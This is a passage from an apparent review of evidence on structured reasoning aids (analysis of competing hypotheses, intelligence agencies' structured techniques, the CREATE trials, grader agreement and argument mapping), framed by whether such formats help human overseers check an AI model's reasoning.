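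Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own experiment, published in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as lead author. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The question was what caused an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the gunpowder bags in too hard, a spark of static electricity, and a gun captain hiding a device among the bags. Nobody has settled the real cause, so the researchers could choose evidence for all three.

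Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. The early rounds favoured the crewman and the gun captain. Later rounds brought evidence against both, and by the end static electricity had the least evidence against it. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the explanations. People in the ACH group rated each item in a matrix as they read, while the others filled in the same matrix only at the end.

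Neither group changed its mind much. The average score for static electricity rose from 22.9 to 31.6 points with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 without it, but individuals varied so widely that this difference could be due to chance. The crewman hypothesis ended with the highest score in both groups.

The researchers measured bias as the correlation between how much people already favoured an explanation and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. Among participants who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, a large reduction in bias. Among former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, not a reliable difference.

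The result for novices is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it is weak. It compares seven people with five, the researchers hadn't planned to recruit by experience, and their significance test counts each person nine times. The timing of the ratings is also a problem, because people who rate evidence at the end may adjust their ratings to fit a conclusion they have already reached. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign of this, but they checked only the experienced participants, for whom ACH had made no difference.

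Participants sometimes treated items as relevant to an explanation when the researchers considered them irrelevant. After the first round, participants without ACH did this 78 times, and 61 of those misreadings favoured the explanation. Participants with ACH did it 101 times, and 53 of those misreadings favoured the explanation. The matrix made the mistakes more balanced but no less frequent. If the same is true of a matrix from a colleague or a model, a reader who finds no slant in it still has reason to check the cells.

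Later tests were no more favourable. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that Whitesmith found no reduction in confirmation bias or in the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. Whitesmith notes that many studies of these biases, including the one by Cheikes and colleagues, had fewer than 50 participants, but argues that a small sample alone doesn't show that a study was too weak to detect an effect.

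*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2020) used a larger sample of 191 law students. Some read about ACH, and the others read general information about biases. They all then read about a criminal case with a main suspect and chose six questions from a list of 24, half of which could produce incriminating information and half exonerating. Students in both groups preferred the exonerating questions and gave exonerating evidence more weight, so there was no bias towards guilt for ACH to correct. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH reported using the matrix.

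### Vague evidence from doubtful sources

Real analysts never get evidence as exact and certain as in the tribe problem, so Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. Each case contained a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants. The informants had grades from NATO's system for rating sources, such as A1 for a completely reliable person with completely credible information. F3 meant that nobody could judge the person's reliability and the information was possibly true.

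The researchers tested coherence, meaning whether a person's judgements agree with one another and with the rules of probability, because the cases had no correct answer. Before seeing any case, participants gave a probability for each phrase and grade, averaging 68% for "likely" and 83% for A1. The researchers could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should conclude from their own estimates.

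In one case, the background check and an F3 informant pointed to a street artist, while an A1 informant named a gang member. The participants' own estimates implied an average probability of 71% that the suspect was a gang member. When asked directly, they said 67%, but they also gave a 51% chance that he was a street artist, for a total of 118%. Scaling both numbers to total 100% lowers the probability of a gang member to about 58%. People in both groups underweighted the evidence in this way, and ACH didn't help.

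ACH did not help on the other comparisons either. About a quarter of final choices contradicted the person's own probabilities, with no clear difference between the groups. The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, which had the same evidence but swapped the roles of gang member and street artist. A consistent person would swap the two probabilities as well. The average discrepancy from this was larger with ACH (22 percentage points) than without it (18), a difference of borderline statistical significance.

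Some participants had said beforehand that a certain grade of informant was no better than a coin toss. A report from such an informant should count equally for both hypotheses, but the ratings in these participants' matrices still leaned towards the one that the informant had named. Reports that participants considered worthless had about 32% of the effect of perfectly reliable ones. The word "consistent" in a cell may therefore show only that a source mentioned the hypothesis, and a reader would have to check the source to find out.

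*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that splits Bayes' rule into separate judgements. As Karvetski and Mandel summarise the results, people's probabilities were less coherent after they used ACH than before, and no more accurate than those of a control group. Participants also tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, so the double counting that a matrix permits in theory also occurs in practice. This tendency grew stronger when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

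### Correcting and averaging the probabilities instead

Mandel and colleagues propose letting analysts reason as they like and then adjusting their probabilities in two steps. The first step makes each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the closest valid set is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. In the British trial, this reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. The second step averages the corrected answers of several analysts. Averaging all 50 reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging only three achieved most of the gain from averaging.

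These figures are less impressive when compared with simple alternatives. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's even after the first repair. Someone who repeated the population shares of 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% would have had an error of 9.5 points, almost the same as the corrected average of all 50 analysts. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because the extremes cancel out and the average approaches 25% for every tribe.

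Averaging did add some information, though. The analysts' averages ranked the tribes more accurately as groups grew, while averages of random numbers did not improve. The analysts evidently knew something about the order of the tribes that was hard to see in any one person's answers. Karvetski and Mandel report that, in the comparison with Bayes' rule, group averages were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and that this gap widened as the groups grew. ACH may therefore reduce the benefit of averaging, but the evidence comes from a single experiment.

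Evidence from working analysts is more encouraging. Mandel and colleagues cite a study of a classified prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where analysts could see and respond to the combined forecast. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than forecasts on the same questions from the usual process. In another study, described by Karvetski and Mandel, analysts gave probabilities for two rival hypotheses in each of eight problems and then chose between them. At first, only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. This rose to 83% after brief training with tree diagrams, which break a population into groups and count the cases in each. These diagrams are also a structured format, but they lead to the correct arithmetic.

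The two repairs can improve an overseer's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, and several overseers could average their estimates with little effort. But the repairs don't help an overseer find the step where an argument goes wrong.

### Do the results apply outside the laboratory?

Dhami and colleagues and Mandel and colleagues expect supporters of ACH to object that the tribe problem is unlike real intelligence work, where analysts aren't given a complete list of hypotheses and the evidence may be vast, ambiguous or deliberately misleading. They see no reason why a method that fails on a well-defined problem should succeed on a messier one.

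Their reply is convincing about the scoring, since vaguer ratings won't fix a faulty rule for adding them up, but less convincing about the other things a matrix is meant to do. Listing hypotheses can't help when the problem statement already names all four, and every untrained analyst noticed this. A table also does little to relieve people's memory when there are only twelve facts. The Iowa experiment had 60 items, but its 24 participants were too few to give a clear answer either way.

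Heuer's claim that a matrix helps colleagues locate their disagreements is also largely untested. Dhami and colleagues describe one experiment in which nine groups of three students worked on a problem together. Bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. But every group used a shared version of ACH, so the experiment can't show whether ACH made the discussion better or worse.

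A half-day course may also be too short. But Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions, so reluctance may be part of the problem. An AI model that filled in the matrix would at least complete every step, however reluctant the person was. But the scoring would still be faulty, and the person would have a different task.

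### Reading a matrix that somebody else filled in

One experiment came much closer to that job. The researchers gave 161 students and staff at a British university, whose average age was 20, finished summaries of evidence and asked them which of two hypotheses was more likely. Each problem had twelve items of evidence, with ratings already supplied, and no time limit. The researchers randomly assigned 55 participants to a standard ACH matrix with the hypotheses in columns, 51 to a matrix with the hypotheses in rows, and 55 to one paragraph per hypothesis, listing the evidence.

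The switch from columns to rows is easy to picture with the earlier checkout example:

| Hypothesis | Engineers installed the new version shortly before the errors | Only card payments failed | Another shop with the same payment company had no trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new version | fits | fits | neutral |
| B: payment company | neutral | fits | does not fit |

Putting the hypotheses in rows instead of columns keeps the contents of the matrix the same, but lets the reader follow one hypothesis from left to right before moving to the next. In a standard ACH matrix, a reader who works along the rows has to keep track of every hypothesis at once.

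The researchers designed the main problem so that anyone who counted only the supporting items of evidence would choose hypothesis A, while anyone who considered the contrary items, alone or with the supporting ones, would choose B. Choosing A was therefore a sign of one form of confirmation bias.

| Layout | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses in columns (standard ACH) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 21 of 55 (38%) |
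| Hypotheses in rows | 20 of 51 (39%) | 31 of 51 (61%) |
| A paragraph for each hypothesis | 37 of 55 (67%) | 18 of 55 (33%) |

The standard matrix, which puts the hypotheses in columns, did about as badly as the paragraphs, and a matrix with the hypotheses in rows did better than both. The advantage of rows over columns is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. By a standard calculation, it could be anywhere from 4 to 41 percentage points.

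The researchers suggest that putting hypotheses in rows helps because people are used to reading from left to right, and because considering one hypothesis at a time puts less strain on memory. They didn't track eye movements or measure memory, so this explanation is a guess. The paragraphs also dealt with one hypothesis at a time and produced the worst result, so the order of reading can't be the whole explanation. An overseer can easily try this layout, since software can transpose a table, but with dozens of items of evidence the rows might become too wide to read comfortably.

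Although the layout affected whether people used contrary evidence, it didn't affect how well they responded to doubts about sources. In another pair of problems, the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, so that a careful reader should switch from A to B. Of the people who chose A the first time, 77% switched with hypotheses in columns, 78% with hypotheses in rows and 75% with paragraphs.

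The reader's background may matter more than the layout. In a companion study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets read the same main problem in the standard ACH layout. Of these, 19% chose A, compared with 62% of the British participants who saw that layout. The two groups also differed in many other ways, including age and nationality, so we can't attribute the whole difference to training. But it is almost twice as large as the difference between the row and column layouts. This suggests that results from students may not predict how professional overseers will read a matrix.

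The Dutch study also gives a reason to doubt Heuer's advice to count only contrary evidence. Two-thirds of the participants weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, and 98% of that group changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted contrary evidence alone changed theirs, but that group had just nine people.

Even this experiment differs from overseeing an AI model in two important ways. Its plain-text version gave each hypothesis its own paragraph of evidence, which makes it closer to a hypothesis set than to a chain of thought. A matrix might do better against long, disorganized reasoning than it did against these paragraphs. The participants also had no reason to doubt the ratings in the cells. They had to draw a conclusion from the table, but they didn't have to find a wrong rating, a missing hypothesis or a false row label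 like the one in the checkout example.

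## What did reviews of structured techniques inside intelligence agencies find?

Laboratory trials show how people handle invented problems after a few hours of training, but intelligence agencies have long used ACH and other structured analytic techniques on real questions. Agencies teach analysts these step-by-step procedures, which are meant to make reasoning explicit and reduce bias. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts list what they are taking for granted and question each item. In scenario analysis, they describe several ways events might develop.

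### How the techniques became official

US agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a year later they wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The commission that investigated the Iraq error found that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions" (quoted in Lengbyer, 2014).

In 2004, Congress passed a reform act that called for standards of analysis, including the use of alternative analyses "where appropriate", and for an official to check that reports met them (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman 2018, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*). The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) took on this job and published the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 version lists nine standards. Among other things, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from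 assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically.

In 2009, the US government published *A Tradecraft Primer*, a guide to 12 techniques. It called ACH highly effective but cited no evidence. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) noted that former intelligence officers had devised most of the techniques, and repeated the objection that ACH ignores base rates. The council's committee responded to presentations in favour of wider use by saying that agencies should judge every method partly by how it performs in conditions as close as possible to those analysts work in.

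Some scholars doubt that poor analysis caused the failures, and mostly blame policymakers. Marcoci and colleagues repeat a story about "Curve Ball", the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The one US intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA that he might not be credible. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, and that those in power probably didn't care whether he knew what he was talking about. A better format for the analysis would have done little to influence policymakers who had already decided to go to war.

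### What RAND found in finished reports

The agencies didn't take up the council's advice quickly. In 2014, researchers from RAND, a US policy research organisation, interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists, and found that none of their agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes these interviews and a pilot review of 63 reports written for policymakers.

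| Sample | Reports | Showed use of a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | scenarios (3), assumptions check, two teams arguing rival cases, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | scenarios (2), a "what if" exercise, indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 | scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

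Only 18 of the 63 reports, or 29%, showed any use of a technique, and the review doesn't describe any of them as using ACH. Analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because almost all of them included a note on how the analysts had done the research.

The reviewers compared the reports against the standards in Directive 203, using their own judgement rather than numerical scores. Reports that used a technique had a clear advantage in considering alternatives, and a smaller one in arguing logically and separating assumptions from judgements. Most reports without a technique predicted a single outcome and assumed that current trends would continue. One had a main conclusion that no event could have disproved, and another relied on an assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge. But many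 reports without a technique were excellent, and few reports of either kind consistently described the quality of their sources.

Reports that used a technique did better at considering alternatives partly by definition, because an analyst who writes three scenarios has considered alternatives even if the scenarios are poor. The reviewers also knew which reports used a technique, since they had to look for one, and Bruce had helped run Heuer's CIA course on deception.

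The best example in the review is a CIA assessment that tested a widely held view. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind the view. For each, they set out the evidence on both sides, noted gaps in the information, and asked what would follow if the assumption were false. An appendix recorded how confident they were in each assumption, how much the conclusion depended on it, and who disagreed. An overseer could use such a list to decide what to check first. However, Artner and colleagues thought it would suit specialists better than senior officials, who rarely have time to retrace the logic behind several possible outcomes.

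The scenario reports were harder to check. Most listed alternative scenarios without explaining how the analysts had arrived at them, so a reader couldn't tell whether they came from a structured method, a panel of experts or the author's intuition. One report stated that two factors would be decisive but gave no reason for choosing those two. Another described the future from a foreign government's point of view without making clear whether that government was considering these possibilities or the analysts had imagined them. Few reports named concrete signs that would show which scenario was coming true.

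None of this shows that the techniques made reports more accurate. The reviewers didn't check whether any prediction came true, and analysts chose when to use a technique, so the reports that used one may have differed from the others in topic or in the analysts' skill. Artner and colleagues also cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios, the most common technique in the sample, made people's predictions less accurate. The reviewers presented their work as a trial run for a much larger study, but the agencies didn't fund one.

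### How many analysts use the techniques

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reports a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency. One in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts used them more if they had more training in analysis and, to a lesser extent, if they thought the techniques were valuable. The survey can't show whether training leads people to use the techniques or whether people who already like them seek out the training.

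Nearly everyone RAND interviewed said many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for short reports with tight deadlines. Yet Coulthart found no reliable link between the time pressure on analysts and their use of the techniques. With 80 people he could have missed a modest link, but lack of time is probably not the only reason some analysts don't use them.

Coulthart also reviewed research on the 12 techniques in the Primer and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the favoured view. Marcoci and colleagues describe the version he published in 2017 less favourably. They say researchers had studied only six of the 12 techniques, credible studies existed for only three, and only one of those three had worked consistently.

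The favourable verdict on ACH is now hard to defend. A year after Coulthart's review was published, Mandel and colleagues reported their trial, which found no gain in accuracy among British analysts. The later experiments by Karvetski and colleagues were also unfavourable. Coulthart's own findings count against ACH's scoring rule, because he concluded that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. Artner and colleagues also cite research in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

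### The case for the techniques, and a theoretical objection

Practitioners have several replies to such results. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson argue that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to do so. Managers told RAND that some regional offices use the techniques widely on hard questions, with good results. Supporters also say that using a technique early saves time later, when colleagues edit the report and agree on its wording.

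Practitioners also object to how researchers test the techniques. Agencies designed many of them for groups, but most experiments test people working alone. Heuer and Pherson reply to Tetlock that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. In a 2009 lecture, Heuer argued that researchers should judge techniques by the quality of the analysis, because the accuracy of a probability estimate is so hard to establish.

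The point about groups is good, because the experiments described earlier hardly tested group discussion. The point about accuracy is weaker. Nobody can tell from one event whether a forecast of 70% was right, but if a hundred such forecasts are accurate, about 70 of the events should happen. Face validity is also weak evidence that a technique works, as the trials of ACH show.

Marcoci and colleagues summarise a theoretical critique by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), who argue that a technique that corrects one bias may produce the opposite bias. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, and so is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If having to list alternatives makes the analyst so cautious that the estimate falls to 50%, the analyst is now underconfident by the same amount. An overseer who overcorrected this way would raise false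 alarms about sound answers.

Chang and colleagues add that splitting a judgement into parts creates more places to go wrong, and that the errors can build up and make the final judgements less consistent. This may have happened in the British trial, where some analysts who used ACH contradicted their own matrices. But Chang and colleagues are describing what could happen, and the size of either effect will vary by technique.

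### The CREATE trials

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, paid for more ambitious tests. Its CREATE programme began in 2016 and funded four university teams to build software that combined structured techniques with crowdsourcing, in which many people contribute to one analysis. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* describes the aim as helping scattered teams assess evidence, find gaps in information and challenge assumptions.

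IARPA also arranged for an independent team to test all four systems. The test relied on volunteers who received little or no pay, and so many dropped out that the organisers stopped it early without useful data, according to *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020). The published results therefore come mainly from teams testing their own software.

One system, SWARM, lets a group of analysts write rival reports, comment on and rate one another's work, and develop the highest-rated report into a shared answer. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports they wrote using their usual methods. The reasoning in the SWARM reports was better by 1.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91% of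 the ordinary ones. But SWARM changed the software, the technique and the amount of collaboration at once, so we can't tell from this trial how much the structure contributed.

The TRACE study came closer to isolating the effect of structure. It recruited US graduates online and had them reason without help, with a conventional technique that had a fixed order of steps, or with TRACE, whose tools they could use in any order. TRACE produced better reasoning than either alternative. This fits a warning relayed by Artner and colleagues that techniques are unlikely to help once they become "box-checking exercises".

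BARD is software that helps a team build a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Valtorta and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the ACH matrix, and then calculates the probabilities. Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people either to use BARD in teams or to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems, one of which tested whether people notice that two pieces of evidence overlap.

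The BARD teams outscored the individuals every week. On the first problem, about smoking and cancer, the teams averaged 7.4 out of 13 and the individuals 3.5. Both groups struggled with the problem about overlapping evidence. On its first part, the teams averaged 5.0 out of 22 and the individuals 2.2. Across the three problems, the teams' advantage ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores.

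These differences overstate what a structured format can do by itself. The experiment compared teams with individuals, and the BARD teams also had report templates that reminded them what to include. The researchers chose problems "ideally suited" to Bayesian networks and supplied the probabilities, which real analysts would have to estimate. Only 28 of the 58 individuals stayed to the end.

In an earlier experiment, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, people worked alone with BARD rather than in teams, while a comparison group had a word processor and general advice on critical thinking. Korb and colleagues report that BARD users did better by 0.8 standard deviations overall, and by 1.4 when the researchers counted only the answers to explicit questions. This is good evidence that a structure can improve individual reasoning when it also combines the evidence correctly, which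 the ACH tally does not do.

Korb and colleagues also tested whether a report's appearance affected its marks. They disguised 15 BARD reports as ordinary ones and 15 ordinary reports as BARD ones, then gave the originals to some markers and the disguised versions to others. The format made no detectable difference. However, the markers had a list of specific points to look for, which left little room for a professional appearance to sway them. An overseer checking an AI model's answer to an open question usually has no such list.

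IARPA had planned three phases over four and a half years, according to its archived page *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)*, but the programme ended in February 2020, about when the second phase was due to finish. That spring, roughly 100 Australian researchers used SWARM to write a report for their government on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. They finished in three weeks, so the software was evidently practical for urgent work, but nobody compared the report with one written without it.

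### Do reviewers agree when they grade analysis?

The CREATE trials measured how well people write reports. ODNI's reviewers have a job closer to an overseer's, because they read finished reports and grade them against the official standards. Their grading form lists separate criteria for quality and describes what counts as poor, fair, good or excellent on each. If two reviewers give the same report very different grades, the grades depend more on the reviewer than on the report.

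Marcoci and colleagues tested a slightly simplified version of the form on postgraduate students in London. In the first experiment, 41 students read the form for about half an hour and then graded 27 reports on invented intelligence problems between them, with three students grading each report. In the second, 36 new students spent another 45 minutes grading a practice report in small groups and agreeing on the marks. They then graded 13 of the 27 reports alone.

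The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 is poor. They also compared the students' grades with overall ratings from members of the SWARM team, who knew the problems well. The researchers added up the marks in two ways, once counting every criterion equally and once giving more weight to evidence and reasoning.

| | Without group practice | With group practice |
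|---|---|---|
| Agreement, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Agreement, more weight on evidence and reasoning | about 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with the experts, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the experts, more weight on evidence and reasoning | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Practice seems to have helped a great deal, but the comparison overstates the benefit. The researchers chose the 13 reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first experiment, and extreme results tend to become less extreme on a second try even if nothing else changes. Students who practised together also graded the same report. If one group settled on generous marking and another on strict marking, this would be counted as a real difference between reports and inflate the agreement score. That score, 0.61, is also based on only ten reports, and its margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89.

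In a larger experiment, fifteen people with experience marking essays received two hours of training, then each graded the same 64 reports over four days. The agreement score for a single grader was 0.37, which is poor. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three graders and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. ODNI already has two people grade each report independently and discuss their grades before a third person checks them. An organisation that has one overseer grade an AI model's answers with a checklist should expect much less reliable results than several graders would give.

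Fifteen graders can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. Some of the graders complained that the form rewarded box-ticking. A report could earn marks for putting assumptions and evidence under separate headings even if its author had separated them badly, and a report that explained its uncertainty wrongly could score lower than one that didn't explain it at all. In the London experiments, practice brought graders closer together on whether a report considered alternatives and expressed uncertainty. They still disagreed substantially about whether it described its sources properly, made accurate judgements and argued logically, and an overseer would expect to find most errors in those three areas.

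## Do argument maps help people judge arguments?

Even after practice, the graders in the London experiments disagreed about whether a report argued logically. Supporters of argument maps hope the maps will make that judgement easier. A map shows support and objections, and can also mark claims that the author never stated.

### How to build a map

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe common conventions for argument maps. Each box holds one claim, with the conclusion at the top. Reasons for the conclusion go below it under a bracket labelled "because", and objections go under a bracket labelled "however". Each reason or objection can have reasons and objections of its own, so the map grows downwards. A dashed border marks an assumption that the argument needs but the author left unstated.

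In an argument map, co-premises are claims that support the conclusion only in combination. They share a bracket and form one reason, while claims that support the conclusion independently get separate brackets. If one co-premise is false, the whole reason fails, but the other reasons are unaffected.

The earlier checkout example contains an argument short enough to map. The model wrote that another shop with the same payment company had no trouble, so the payment company was not at fault. A first attempt at a map has two boxes, one for the conclusion and one for the other shop. Twardy, in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, recommends checking such a map with the "Rabbit Rule". Nobody can reach a conclusion about rabbits without having mentioned rabbits, so every meaningful term in the conclusion must also appear in each reason for it. Here the conclusion is about fault and the reason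 doesn't mention fault, so a premise is missing. With that premise and one objection added, the map looks like this:

- Conclusion: the payment company is not at fault.
  - Because (co-premises):
    - Another shop with the same payment company had no trouble.
    - Unstated: if the payment company were at fault, the other shop would have had trouble too.
      - However: the company may process the two shops' payments on different servers.

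The unstated premise could easily be false, and the owner now has a specific question to ask the payment company. The original sentence had the same gap, but readers tend to fill such gaps without noticing. Twardy's students all knew the Rabbit Rule, but for the first half of the course they usually left out the unstated premise that the argument most depended on.

The rule only matches words, so it can't detect when a word is used in two senses. In Twardy's example, a crust of bread is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a juicy steak, so the crust seems to be better than the steak. The map of this argument passes the check.

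The person drawing the map can also get an unstated premise wrong. When Twardy's students mapped arguments about cognitive bias, they often supplied the premise "People see what they expect", which describes delusion better than ordinary bias. An overseer given such a map might raise a false alarm by rejecting an argument that nobody had made.

Mapping is also slow. Twardy estimates that carefully mapping two paragraphs takes at least half an hour, and spent more than an hour mapping a familiar argument by the philosopher David Hume.

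### What students gain from making maps

Most research on argument maps concerns students who learn to make them. Cullen and colleagues studied a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. It ran seven times between 2013 and 2017, with 15 students each time. The students spent at least ten hours a week mapping arguments from philosophy papers and received individual written feedback every week. The researchers compared them with 56 other first-year students, recruited mainly from those who had been interested in the seminar but hadn't got a place.

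Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on average and the comparison group by 0.5. Cullen and colleagues report this advantage as 0.71 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 1.04.

That figure divides the advantage by the spread of the students' gains. Dividing by the spread of their starting scores gives about 0.5, and is closer to how the other studies below measure gains. The seminar students also started 1.5 questions behind, and people with low first scores tend to improve more on a second test. When the researchers allowed for this, the advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or slightly under 0.4 standard deviations. That is still a worthwhile improvement and is unlikely to be due to chance.

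The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays on the same topics by 44 students from a philosophy lecture course. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar gave the seminar students an average of 7.5 out of 9 for understanding the arguments, and the lecture students 5.8. The seminar essays were also more accurate and better organised.

Older results come from the University of Melbourne, where Tim van Gelder developed a course and software for argument mapping. His students improved by about 0.8 standard deviations in a semester on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a multiple-choice test of reasoning. Twardy, a sceptical researcher from a nearby university, then took over the lectures, partly to find out whether the gains depended on van Gelder's enthusiasm for the method. The course's roughly 135 students improved by an average of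 0.72 standard deviations. A novice lecturer could evidently get similar results, although van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups.

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pools 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course that used argument mapping. The table compares the pooled result with averages van Gelder takes from other reviews.

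| | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One semester of college | 0.11 |
| College courses in critical thinking generally | 0.34 |
| Courses with argument mapping (26 studies) | 0.7 |
| The 15 courses with the most intensive mapping | 0.85 |

Twardy cites an estimate that three years of undergraduate education produce a gain of about 0.55 on the California test. On these figures, one semester of mapping improves scores more than those three years do. But the figures come from separate sets of studies, with different students, teachers and tests, and many of the 26 mapping studies are unpublished. Van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a course with mapping or a similar course without it.

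### How much of the gain comes from the maps?

The students at Princeton had applied for a demanding seminar on analysing arguments. The researchers chose comparison students who had also wanted a place, which reduces self-selection bias but doesn't remove it. Seminar students may also have tried harder on the final test than volunteers who received $20 or nothing, and Van Gelder notes that effort has a large effect on scores.

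A bigger problem is that the two groups got different amounts of practice. The students who made maps spent ten hours a week reading carefully and got detailed feedback from instructors, which might have improved their reasoning even without the maps. The comparison group took ordinary Princeton classes, with no special training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues say their study can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the teaching.

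*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) reports a trial with 81 psychology students at the University of Galway. For eight weeks, one group learned argument mapping, another learned to write hierarchical outlines, which organise an argument as an indented list without boxes or arrows, and a control group learned neither. At the end, the mapping group scored higher than the control group on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group scored higher than the control group on analysis and inductive reasoning. The mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly from each other.

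This suggests that much of the benefit comes from working out how an argument fits together, and that an indented list may work as well as a diagram. But the trial was small. If the three groups were about equal in size, a standard calculation shows it would have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time.

Van Gelder responds to disappointing results by arguing that the Melbourne method depended on both a great deal of practice and software for doing that practice with maps. Other teachers who try to replicate his results usually keep the maps but drop most of the practice, because it takes so much staff time. They then find small gains, which he says is what anyone should expect.

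His pooled results fit this explanation, since the courses with the most intensive mapping had the largest gains. But those courses also had more homework and more skilled instructors, so the pattern doesn't show that maps make practice more effective. A fair test would give two groups the same amount of practice and feedback, one with maps and one with prose. Twardy suspects that the mapping group would improve more, but admits that this could be wrong. Van Gelder's reply suggests that maps are unlikely to help overseers who haven't trained with them.

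### Doubts about the tests

*The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (Van der Brugge, 2018) questions what critical thinking tests measure. Most don't meet the usual standards for psychological tests, and it is unclear whether the reliable ones measure anything beyond intelligence or careful reading. Van der Brugge, who also worked on the Princeton study, still considers argument mapping the teaching method with the clearest case for effectiveness.

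Cullen and colleagues report that the California test's questions don't measure one skill consistently, and that its two versions differ in difficulty but share some questions. In a project that gave students both the California test and LSAT questions, the gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. If the same ratio applied to van Gelder's average gain of 0.7, the gain on the LSAT would be about 0.23. The Princeton students did much better than that, perhaps because they practised on difficult texts or were unusually keen.

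A test can also be too close to the training. The LSAT questions looked very different from the seminar exercises, so students couldn't succeed by repeating what they had practised. Both involved analysing arguments, but this overlap matters little here because an overseer needs the same skill. The problem is more serious when researchers grade the students' maps, since a student can get better at drawing maps without getting better at judging arguments. In *Charting the field*, Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) found that nine of the 45 studies they reviewed used students' maps as the outcome measure.

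Chang and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. They conclude that the tools look promising but that robust evidence is scarce, despite a sharp rise in publications in 2022 and 2023. Of these studies, 34 were quasi-experiments, which compare groups without full random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

Van der Brugge attributes the gains to maps helping teachers and students communicate. In Twardy's classes, for example, students kept placing a theory underneath the experimental results that supported it, as if the theory were the reason to believe the results. Their maps made it obvious that they had confused reasons with explanations, and most of them corrected the mistake within another map or two. The same confusion could have gone unnoticed in an essay, because "reason" has both meanings in ordinary English. Someone reading a finished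 map alone has no teacher to correct such mistakes.

### Reading a finished map

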